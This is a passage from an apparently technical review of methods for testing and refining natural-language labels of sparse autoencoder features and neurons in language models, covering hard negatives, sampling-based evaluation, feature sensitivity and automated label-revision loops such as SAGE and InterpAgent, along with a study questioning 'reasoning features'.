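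The search by direction also finds only confusions that the dictionary separates into different features. If no nearby feature fires on contracts, contracts won't appear among the negatives, and the label "legal writing" may pass the test even if it is too broad. A search by meaning could find them, but an interpreter who has misunderstood the feature will search in the wrong place. Delisle and Tan did not try searching by meaning, so their results can't show which method catches more over-broad labels.

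### Drawing tests from the label

Huang's team tested labels more directly by generating text that fits the label and checking whether the neuron fires. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each. The team checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To find cases where a neuron fired on text that didn't fit its label, they collected text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label.

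The neurons were silent on 36% of the text that fit their labels, and the labels missed half of the text on which the neurons fired, so many labels were too broad in one way and too narrow in another. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The average F1, which accounts for both kinds of error, was 0.56.

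The labels' original scores did not predict which of the 300 were accurate. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They come from neurons, not SAE features, in a 2019 model, and GPT-4 wrote the labels in 2023. The team also counted any activity above zero as firing, so a barely active token counted as much as a strongly active one. Because GPT-3.5 chose the test words, they may not appear in the same proportions as in ordinary text. A neuron that responds to the common words in a category but not the rare ones could therefore score worse than it would on a corpus.

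Huang's team also found that many labels were too vague to test properly. Over 30% of the labels in OpenAI's full collection contained the phrase "related to". Others had the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. The team excluded ambiguous sentences, so the error rates don't reflect this vagueness. When writing a label, an interpreter can avoid the problem by listing a few inputs on which the feature should be silent.

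### Sampling across all inputs

Hard negatives and text drawn from the label over-represent difficult cases. They can expose an error, but they don't directly show how common it is in ordinary text. Researchers can estimate its frequency by oversampling informative inputs and then correcting for the oversampling.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for neurons in two image models. They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activity and people's judgements of whether the label fits, across all 50,000 images in a standard test set. Having three people judge every image for one label would cost about $600. A small random sample would be cheap but would often contain no images that fit the label.

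They therefore used a cheap image model, SigLIP, to guess how well the label fits each image. They sampled more heavily where both the guess and the neuron's activity were far from average, and gave each sampled image a weight that cancels the extra chance of choosing it:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Here $S$ is the sample, $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activity on image $i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ is the human judgement, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Uniform sampling would choose image $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the new method chooses it with probability $q_i$. An image that the new method is 50 times more likely to choose than uniform sampling therefore gets one fiftieth of the weight. The new method reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer images.

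Human error was the other obstacle. The crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 1% of images show a lizard, a single "yes" is wrong 94% of the time, because mistakes about the other 99% far outnumber the real lizards. Even if two people both answer "yes", the probability of a lizard is only 31%. The researchers combined the answers using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's guess as the starting probability, and needed about a fifth as many ratings as with majority voting or averaging. Together, the two savings cut the estimated cost of judging 1,000 labels from $108,000 to $720.

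The labels did poorly on this stricter test. The best of five labelling methods had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others had 0.12 to 0.16. The researchers suggest that the best method did better because it was the only one that tried to fit the whole range of activity, while methods that focused on the strongest examples often produced labels that were too specific.

The researchers used SigLIP in both the winning method and the evaluation, which could have favoured that method. When they replaced SigLIP's estimates with the same starting probability for every image, the method still led for both networks, but by less. In the second network, its lead over the runner-up fell from 0.052 to 0.028, with standard errors of nearly 0.02 on each score. The researchers still used SigLIP to choose images, so this check removes only part of its influence.

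The study did not cover SAE features or text, but the method should transfer. In the court-citation example, a cheap language model could mark the excerpts that seem to fit "legal writing". If it marked them perfectly, 20 random marked excerpts would give an estimate of 38%, give or take about 21 percentage points, for the share that activate the feature, which is enough to reject the label. A uniform sample would need about 800 excerpts to include 20 of legal writing. If the model missed some kinds of legal text, the reduction in sample size would be smaller, and the researchers would need to keep sampling a few unmarked excerpts to detect the misses.

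### When the feature itself is inconsistent

A feature can stay silent on text that fits its label even when the interpreter chose the label well. It may respond to most examples of an idea and miss others for reasons that a short label can't state. One known cause is absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, so a "math" feature may stay silent on algebra when a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead.

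Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features for this kind of inconsistency without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, they had also given the model an automated label for the feature, and the new texts activated the feature less often. They think this was because some labels were too general, which would mean the model wrote texts that fit the label but not the feature.

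Most features did well, but in an SAE with a million features, 82 of 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower. For 23 of them, it was 0.2 or lower. Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so chance accounts for some of the 82. A feature that responds to 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or lower, so the 23 are much stronger evidence of low sensitivity.

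The new texts might have failed to activate the features because they were poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 of these failures with 24 real examples that activated the features and 16 texts written for unrelated features, without telling the raters each text's type. The raters called 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples, and judged only one failure unrelated. At least one author helped with the ratings, but hiding the type of text protected this comparison fairly well from bias.

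Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages exclude features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text around the firing token. In the million-feature SAEs, these filters removed 79% of the sample, and the remaining features were probably the more common and simpler ones.

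Used alongside hard negatives, the test helps show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If a feature labeled "legal writing" is silent on contracts but fires on nearly every new text with a court citation, the feature is consistent and a better label will fix the problem. If it instead misses half of the new citations, a better label won't make it a reliable detector.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

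Templeton and colleagues labeled the best-known SAE feature "Golden Gate Bridge". The label fits the feature's strongest activations, which are essentially all references to the bridge, but it doesn't cover the weaker activations on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. If the label were complete, the feature would stay silent on text about Alcatraz or the Eiffel Tower.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 examples where the feature fired, on a scale from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for a clean match. They plotted the ratings against activation strength. All the strongly activating text matched the name, and the match got worse as activation weakened. The researchers had selected this feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, so the plot doesn't show how a typical feature behaves.

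Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that strong activations are a small minority, and compared naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". Judging by eye from the same plot, Aizi estimated that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's ratings.

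Both sides accept that strong activity means the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues artificially raised the feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two sides disagree about how much the weak activity matters. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that rounding weak ones to zero can make features more specific without harming the SAE's reconstruction much. They also list several possible causes of the weak activity that can't be distinguished from their ratings, including interference from other features, a response to related ideas and a slightly inaccurate label.

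The result can depend heavily on whether one counts how often a feature fires or adds up its activation. Suppose 10% of activations are strong and average 60% of the maximum, while the other 90% average 5% of the maximum. Strong activations are then a tenth of all firings but 57% of the total activation. A researcher studying what the feature mostly contributes to the model can reasonably emphasise the 57%. But an alarm that goes off whenever the feature fires will give nine false alarms for every real one. Aizi makes this point about another of the paper's features, for errors in computer code, arguing that an alarm based on it would go off too often and that raising the cut-off would let some errors through.

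Neither the ratings nor the criticism shows how often the feature is silent when the bridge does appear. Templeton and colleagues ran a basic check on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation in every one. That is encouraging, but the sentences are few and all define the bridge. Aizi suggested a better test, searching a large corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation each time. A researcher could run the same search for "Alcatraz" and "Bay Bridge" to get hard negatives.

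A fair label would be something like "the Golden Gate Bridge when strongly active; when weakly active, sometimes other landmarks or bridges, and often nothing clearly related". The label should come with the cut-off for strong activity, the share of the feature's activations above that cut-off, and the share of mentions of the bridge that reach it.

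## Searching for counterexamples to improve a label

Scoring a label measures how good it is but doesn't improve it. Several teams have built loops that also use the failures to revise the label. A language model proposes a label. In each round, it writes some texts on which the feature should fire if the label is right and others on which it should not. A program runs the texts through the network, and the language model revises the label if the feature's activity contradicts it.

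For the court-citation feature and its over-broad label "legal writing", a first round might go like this:

| Test text | Prediction from "legal writing" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling that cites an earlier case | Fires | Fires |
| A clause from a tenancy agreement | Fires | Silent |
| A recipe for lentil soup | Silent | Silent |
| A news story that gives the citation of a court decision | Silent | Fires |

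The feature does not fire on the tenancy agreement, though the original label covers it, and does fire on the news story, which the label does not cover. The revised label "citations of court decisions" fits all four results. The recipe adds almost no evidence, because the feature would be expected not to fire on it under nearly any label. A matched negative is more useful. This is a copy of a text that should make the feature fire, with one thing changed, such as a ruling with its citation removed. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, which is a good reason to construct inputs instead of sampling them.

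Twelve constructed texts are enough to catch a label that is much too broad. The feature fires on 38% of legal writing, so twelve varied legal texts would all activate it only about once in 110,000 attempts. But if a feature fires on 90% of the text that fits its label, all twelve texts will activate it 28% of the time, and the loop will produce no counterexamples.

### Early revisions at OpenAI

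In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to a neuron's label, then revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The team already knew that its labels tended to be too broad. In its summary, OpenAI reported that these revisions raised the labels' scores but did not say by how much.

Neurons that respond to a topic only in some contexts are easy to mislabel. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gave GPT-4 puzzles with known answers. In one, the correct label was negated language about something being stopped or prevented. With the original instructions, GPT-4 answered "verbs related to cessation or stopping", leaving out the negation. With different instructions, it answered "negative sentences using the verb 'stop' in the future or present tense", which the paper counts as correct.

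Changing the instructions was enough to fix an over-broad label here, so a higher score after a revision doesn't prove that the counterexamples helped. The model may have benefited from another attempt or from more data. A control could separate these explanations by having the same model revise the same label with an equal number of extra texts that weren't chosen to challenge it.

### Close negatives and labels with several parts

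In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address both over-broad labels and polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things. To expose over-broad labels, they test against hard negatives selected by similarity.

The labels are also divided into separate components. Suppose a feature fires on court citations and on references to Bible verses. An interpreter who has to cover both in one phrase might write "references to authoritative texts", which also covers textbooks and scientific papers. Using two components, "court citations" and "Bible verses", avoids this, and a counterexample to one doesn't count against the other.

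Ma and colleagues refine their labels with a tree-based method. In general, a tree of revisions keeps several versions of a label available, so the search can return to an earlier one after a bad change, while in a single chain each revision starts from the latest version.

Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree-based method both improved the labels, and that testing on close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. This agrees with the lower scores that Delisle and Tan got with hard negatives. A loop does need separate negatives for revising and for testing. Researchers can also use counterexamples to reject a claim about a feature outright, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

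### SAGE

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop among four agents, all of them GPT-5. The Explainer reads a feature's ten top-activating examples and proposes four labels. The Designer writes texts to test the labels, the Analyzer examines the feature's activity on them, and the Reviewer decides what to do with each label.

The system accepts a label when the feature responds to the test texts as predicted, and rewrites the label after a partial match. If the feature's activity directly contradicts the label, the system keeps the label and writes a different test text. It rejects the label only after repeated failures. Retrying makes sense if the test text was faulty, but it also gives a wrong label several chances to pass, since one of the new texts may happen to fit it.

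The paper's best examples are clear corrections of over-broad labels. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of the language model Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions using "n't". The loop tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the label to "can't". For a Gemma feature that responds to locks in computer code, the loop tested "He turned the lock on the door", which did not activate the feature, and the final label excludes everyday uses of "lock". Another label lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as activating its feature, and "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster" as not activating it. Exclusions like these make a label much easier to test, although a long list of them may only describe the sentences that the loop happened to try.

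Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten random features from each of four layers in three networks, using GPT-5 to write the labels for both. To measure generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone. The score is the share of sentences on which the feature reaches at least half of the highest activation in its top ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score, like OpenAI's, on held-out examples. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

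| Network | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose by an average of 0.28, but predictive accuracy on unseen text rose by only 0.07. This may partly be because generative accuracy resembles the test inside the loop, where a model writes a text from a label and checks whether the feature fires. Generative accuracy also doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. The label "citations of US Supreme Court decisions" could score 100% for the court-citation feature while missing every citation from other courts.

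Predictive accuracy can detect that error, and it didn't drop in any of the 12 layers tested, so SAGE probably didn't get its gains just by making labels narrower. The small rise in accuracy may even understate the improvement. Han and colleagues sampled the held-out examples from groups with high, medium and low activity. These may include few uses of "won't" or "don't", and the labels "n't" and "can't" would then lead to nearly the same predictions. EleutherAI's "stop" example showed the same problem. A test on held-out hard negatives would give a fairer estimate.

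### InterpAgent and its seven scores

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar loop called InterpAgent. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not, and records the feature's activity on all 24. It then ranks the competing labels on seven scores, looks at the weakest scores and proposes revisions that differ from earlier attempts. The label with the best average rank is selected.

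| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | Whether a model using the label can tell five firing examples from five silent ones |
| Fuzzing F1 | Whether the model accepts marked tokens as the cause of the firing |
| Surprisal AUROC | How much better the firing examples fit the label than the silent ones, as rated by the model |
| Embedding similarity | How much closer the firing examples are to the label's wording |
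| p-value | Whether activity is significantly higher on the positive texts than on the negatives |
| Cohen's d | The size of that difference in standard deviations |
| Judge's rating | How well the label fits up to ten top-activating examples |

Some of these scores are poor guides to whether a label is too broad. To compute the fuzzing score, InterpAgent marks one or two random tokens in an example where the feature fires and counts a "yes" from the model as a success, according to its appendix, whereas Paulo and colleagues gave credit for rejecting wrong marks. InterpAgent's version favors "legal writing" over "court citations", because every token in a legal passage belongs to legal writing. The judge's rating uses only top-activating examples, so it cannot detect texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature. The p-value and Cohen's d do use the feature's activity, but both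 come from the same measurements, so a lucky set of test texts improves two of the seven ranks.

One feature shows how the scores behave. Its one-shot label, which the model wrote from top-activating examples without any testing, described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. This missed the fact that the text was in informal French. All four refined labels mention French:

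| Label | Detection F1 | Cohen's d | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| First revision | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Fourth revision | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Third revision | 1.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| One-shot label | 0.89 | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The loop corrected a serious mistake here. But the four revisions are close paraphrases, all describing informal French in discussions of technology, yet their Cohen's d ranges from 2.53 to −0.72. The negative value means that the feature was more active on texts that should not activate it than on texts that should. Each label apparently had its own test texts, so the differences in score probably come mostly from the texts.

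All four revisions of the label also kept the part about technology. To check whether it belongs there, a labeler could test the feature on French and English versions of two passages, one about computers and one about cooking. If the French cooking passage activates the feature as strongly as the French computer passage, the label should not mention technology.

In another case, InterpAgent marked a feature as polysemantic because different labels had similar support. The best label, "Coding snippets and equations", came from the part of the system that searches for features. The one-shot label, about medical research, ranked second, above all four revisions, which mixed subjects such as pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms. Five of the six labels had a perfect detection score, even though code and medical research are very different subjects. The feature may well have several meanings,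 but a test that is too easy can also make a feature look polysemantic, because several wrong labels will pass it.

### How often a refined label would win by chance

In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result, a refined label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, each ranking includes up to four refined labels and only one one-shot label, and it counts as a win for refinement if any refined label comes first.

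If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would win 80% of the time. If the four refined labels always got identical scores, they would act as one competitor and win 50%. To estimate the cases in between, let the one-shot label's score be $b$ and the score of refined label $i$ be

$$r_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,u + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i$$

where $b$, $u$ and the $e_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The shared part $u$ gives the refined scores a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. All five labels have the same average quality, so refinement achieves nothing in this model, yet the share of features won by a refined label is well above half:

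| Correlation between refined labels' scores | Wins for a refined label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

The result for GPT-4o mini is what chance would produce at a correlation of about 0.8. The reported 63.5% also gives equal weight to a layer with 100 features and one with 1,500. The figure is about 61% when every feature counts equally.

The breakdown by revision is more informative. It gives the percentage of features for which each label ranked first:

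| Model and layer | Features | One-shot | First revision | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

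With Claude and Gemini, the five labels won about equally often. In a chi-squared test, none of these three rows differed significantly from equal chances of winning (p = 0.88, 0.51 and 0.27). The 83.3% for Claude is 50 of 60 features, and chance alone could give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won far more often than any single revision. The first revision rarely won, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that improvement tends to appear within the first one or two rounds.

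This doesn't prove that refinement failed. If the refined labels' scores had a correlation of 0.5, chance would give 71%, and Gemini's result over 300 features would be about three standard errors above that. The paper doesn't report the correlation, but the French example suggests that it may be low, because near-identical labels got very different scores on the two activity measures. The instruction to make revisions different from earlier attempts would lower it further.

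Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also infer that more capable models refine labels better, because the share of refined winners rises from GPT-4o mini to Gemini to Claude. The rise could also occur if more capable models write more varied revisions, which would lower the correlation and move the chance result from 63% towards 80% even if no revision were better than the original.

The paper also does not state that the final ranking used inputs that were new to the loop. The agent's published instructions are to fetch examples from Neuronpedia when forming a hypothesis and again when ranking the results. If the same examples are used both times, a revised label can rank first because it describes them more closely, even if it is no better at predicting new ones.

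### When one model writes both the label and the test

In InterpAgent's default setting, a single language model proposes the labels, writes the test texts and criticises the results. This can bias the tests even if the model doesn't deliberately favour its own label. Suppose the model has read ten passages full of court citations and labelled the feature "legal writing". When asked for legal texts, it may well put a citation in each of them, as in the examples it read. All 12 texts then activate the feature, 12 recipes and weather reports don't, and the label passes every test although it is too broad.

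Such a test measures the information the model has about the feature, including what it left out of the label. SAGE has the same weakness, since its test texts draw on evidence from earlier rounds as well as the label. Giving the roles different names doesn't help if GPT-5 performs all of them with the same evidence. Neither paper compares a loop that shares the evidence with one that hides it, so the size of the bias is unknown.

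SAGE's instructions require at least one hypothesis about what would not activate the feature. Its reviewer can also ask for further tests, including negative ones, for up to three rounds. These prompts are useful, but the model choosing the negative tests may share the original misunderstanding. Similar instructions helped the models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested but did not solve the problem.

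InterpAgent's instructions also contain a check that could introduce confirmation bias. The agent often receives features that another part of the system found by searching for a topic, such as French. Before writing a hypothesis, it uses a language model to judge whether the feature relates to any of the topics under study, and stops if the answer is no. It repeats the check on its first hypothesis. This saves money when the aim is to find French features. But if the search picked a feature by mistake, the check tends to remove evidence of the mistake, and all the remaining labels will agree with the topic.

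The stopping rule is another source of error. By default, the agent runs up to three rounds of 24 tests and stops once a label reaches 80% accuracy and the critic is confident enough. Suppose a label predicts 70% of tests correctly and revision never improves it. It has an 11% chance of reaching 80% in any one round, but a 30% chance of doing so at least once in three rounds. The accuracy in the round that ends the loop will therefore tend to be too high. A final round of new tests, run once the label is fixed, would correct this.

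### Separating the writer from the tester

*SAEExplainer* first trains an explainer model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then proposes several labels for each new feature, and a second model writes a set of texts that express each label. The method uses the target network's activity on those texts to choose the best label, then trains the explainer to prefer it to a plausible label whose texts activated the feature less. After two such rounds, the researchers tested the explainer on features it had not seen.

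This removes the explainer's control over the test, but the score can still reward over-broad labels because it uses only the highest activation that any of a label's texts produces. If the second model writes five varied legal texts for "legal writing", at least one will activate the court-citation feature 91% of the time, and the texts that don't activate it do not lower the label's score. Scoring by the share of texts that activate the feature would penalise over-broad labels more reliably.

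Rewarding the highest activation may also encourage labels that list every strong trigger. For a feature related to the programming language Dart, SAEExplainer's label names the language, a library, a file, a class and two concepts. A test sentence containing most of these produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. Neuronpedia's label, about web development and coding in general, led to a sentence about HTML that didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label is clearly better, but the artificial sentence doesn't show how the feature usually behaves.

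On unseen features, SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six combinations of network and layer, beating the best alternative labels by 3 to 9 percentage points. On a measure of how well a label captures the inputs that activate a feature, it ranged from 2 points worse to 9 points better. As with SAGE, the advantage was more consistent on the measure closest to what the method optimises.

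Another approach generates texts without using a label. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that takes a direction inside a network and writes texts to activate it. The model wrote 64 texts for each of 512 SAE features, and the researchers kept the 16 that activated the feature most strongly. A language model wrote a label from these, and a judge used the label to classify held-out text. The generator had been trained on directions from a different SAE, not on the features tested. An earlier guess about a feature's meaning can't bias the texts, because the generator isn't given one. But the label is still based only on texts that activate the feature strongly, so a loop for improving labels would need hard negatives from another source.

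Labels can do much worse when outsiders test them than in a project's own scoring, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed for OpenAI's labels. Neither SAGE nor InterpAgent had such an outside test, or blinded human raters like those Liu and colleagues used for DAFI.

A fair comparison would give one-shot labelling as many attempts as the loop. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent's loop cost $0.0061 per feature, about 30 times as much as a single one-shot label, so four extra one-shot labels would add little to the cost. Researchers could use one set of texts to choose the best of the five one-shot labels and the best refined label, then compare the two on fresh firing examples and hard negatives. By chance, each would win 50% of the time. With 300 features, as in the Gemini experiment, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%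 for the loop.

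## Searching for counterexamples to refute claims about reasoning features

A search for counterexamples can improve a label or show that it is wrong. The most thorough attempt to refute a type of published claim this way is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a 2026 study from UC Berkeley and UCSF. Two of its authors had worked on the label-revision method of Ma and colleagues. The study tested whether features that other researchers would call "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or only to the words that tend to come with it. None of the features it examined passed its tests for responding to reasoning itself.

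### How researchers picked the features

Researchers usually find candidate reasoning features by contrastive selection. They compare chain of thought, which is text in which a model works through a problem step by step, with other text, and pick the features that are much more active on the chain of thought. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025) tested two small models on maths problems with and without step-by-step prompting. Copying a small set of features from the step-by-step run into the plain run raised the log-probability of the answer.

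In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ranked features with their ReasonScore, which measures how active a feature is on words common in reasoning, such as "wait" and "but". Amplifying the chosen features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the model's reasoning 20.5% longer.

Chain of thought differs from ordinary text in its wording as well as its reasoning. It is full of phrases like "first, I need to", so a feature that responds only to that phrase would look like a reasoning feature.

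The Berkeley team selected its own candidate features from six open models. It took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from a reasoning corpus, either hard maths problems or general questions, and 1,000 from general text. It recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the reasoning and general-text averages in standard deviations. The top 100 became candidates.

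Two of the study's results suggest that the candidate features were poor detectors of reasoning from the start. When the team ranked one model's features by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged 0.667. This means that, given a random pair of one reasoning and one non-reasoning passage, a typical feature was more active on the reasoning passage only about two-thirds of the time. The top features also depended heavily on the corpus. For the Gemma 3 models, the two corpora shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at any one layer.

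The team also offers a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activations for a reasoning passage are

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over many other directions. If the dictionary has one feature per direction, an SAE with a penalty of $\lambda$ on total activity reduces every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to zero. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 90% of its size. The rest keeps 59% of its squared length if it covers 10 directions, 15% if it covers 100, and less than 0.1% if it covers 1,000. The model is deliberately simple, and a trained SAE could learn a direction that many kinds of reasoning share. It shows why the cue is cheaper to represent.

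### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

The paper sets three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, must not fire on other text just because it contains phrases typical of reasoning, and must keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning.

To test the second criterion, the team found the words and short phrases on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few into ordinary passages. There were eight ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the front or scattering them through the text. The team compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its largest response. Adding up the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning corpus, gives these totals:

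| Largest increase in activation (Cohen's d) | Paper's term | Share of 1,400 candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| Below 0.2 or not significant | Context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates responded, combines the first three rows. Across all 22 configurations, including those in the appendices, the range is 43% to 96%. Taking the best of eight attempts did not create these responses by chance, because with 500 passages in each group, a feature with no real response would reach 0.2 less than 1% of the time. But an effect of 0.2 is small, since a random altered passage then activates the feature more than a random unaltered one only about 56% of the time. The 44% in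 the first row is therefore better evidence that words alone drive the feature.

In the main configuration with the fewest responsive features, inserting words raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning, which the paper describes as parity. The median rose only from 26 to 69, less than halfway to the 144 for real reasoning, so a few very active features account for much of the match between the means.

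The experiment had no control that inserted three unrelated words, so some of the response could come from disrupting the passage. A feature that responds to cue words might also respond to reasoning. For example, it might fire on "wait" and on a change of plan that doesn't use the word. The team tested rewritten reasoning only on features that had not responded to inserted words, so for most candidates the study shows only that they fire on text their labels don't describe.

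Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) independently repeated this step on 100 features of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*. They found 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes. The original counts for that model and the maths corpus were 46, 12, 19 and 23.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to inserted words went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro read a feature's strongest tokens and several passages that activated it, then proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting. In each round, it wrote five passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly.

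A program then measured the feature's activation on each passage. Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A non-reasoning passage counted as a counterexample only if the activation exceeded $0.5M$, and a paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted only if the activation stayed below $0.05M$. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then read all the evidence and decided whether the feature was genuine.

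Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, was active on worked arithmetic problems, but Gemini concluded that it was detecting the phrase "First, I need to". A passage that began "First, I need to wipe the table" activated it strongly, while a paraphrase about dividing nine cookies among three friends, without the phrase, did not. Other features responded to different stylistic habits, such as using adverbs like "effectively" and "thoroughly".

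Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine.

### What ten rounds of searching can show

A long enough search will find exceptions to nearly any label. Ten rounds allow 50 texts of each kind, and three failures of each kind were enough to end the search. Suppose every text has the same independent chance of breaking the label, whichever kind it is. The chance of reaching three of each is then:

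| Chance that one text breaks the label | Three of each within two rounds | Three of each within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | less than 0.1% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 79% |
| 20% | 10% | more than 99% |
| 40% | 69% | more than 99% |

A feature that behaves correctly on 90% of texts designed to make it fail would be remarkably good, but it would usually fail at least once in ten rounds. Gemini also learned from earlier rounds, which would make failure even more likely. The fact that no feature passed is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of how bad the labels were.

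The speed of the search is more informative. Of the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, three quarters needed at most two, and only three features used all ten. Under the simple model above, this implies that each text had about a 40% chance of breaking the label. The thresholds were also demanding, since a counterexample had to move the feature most of the way between its two extremes, so labels that broke this easily are poor descriptions.

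The team did not run the same procedure on features with well-supported labels, so we still don't know how quickly a good label would fail it. The paraphrases started from the passages with the highest activations, and almost any rewriting of an extreme case will lower the activation somewhat. A comparison group would show how much rewriting alone lowers it.

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature would probably do well on half of the test, because text in other scripts hardly ever activates it strongly. It would be a poor comparison for the other half, because a paraphrase in Arabic still uses Arabic script, whereas reasoning can be worded in many ways. A fair comparison needs labels about meaning, such as "grief" or "volcanoes", which a writer can express without the obvious words.

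### One model in every role

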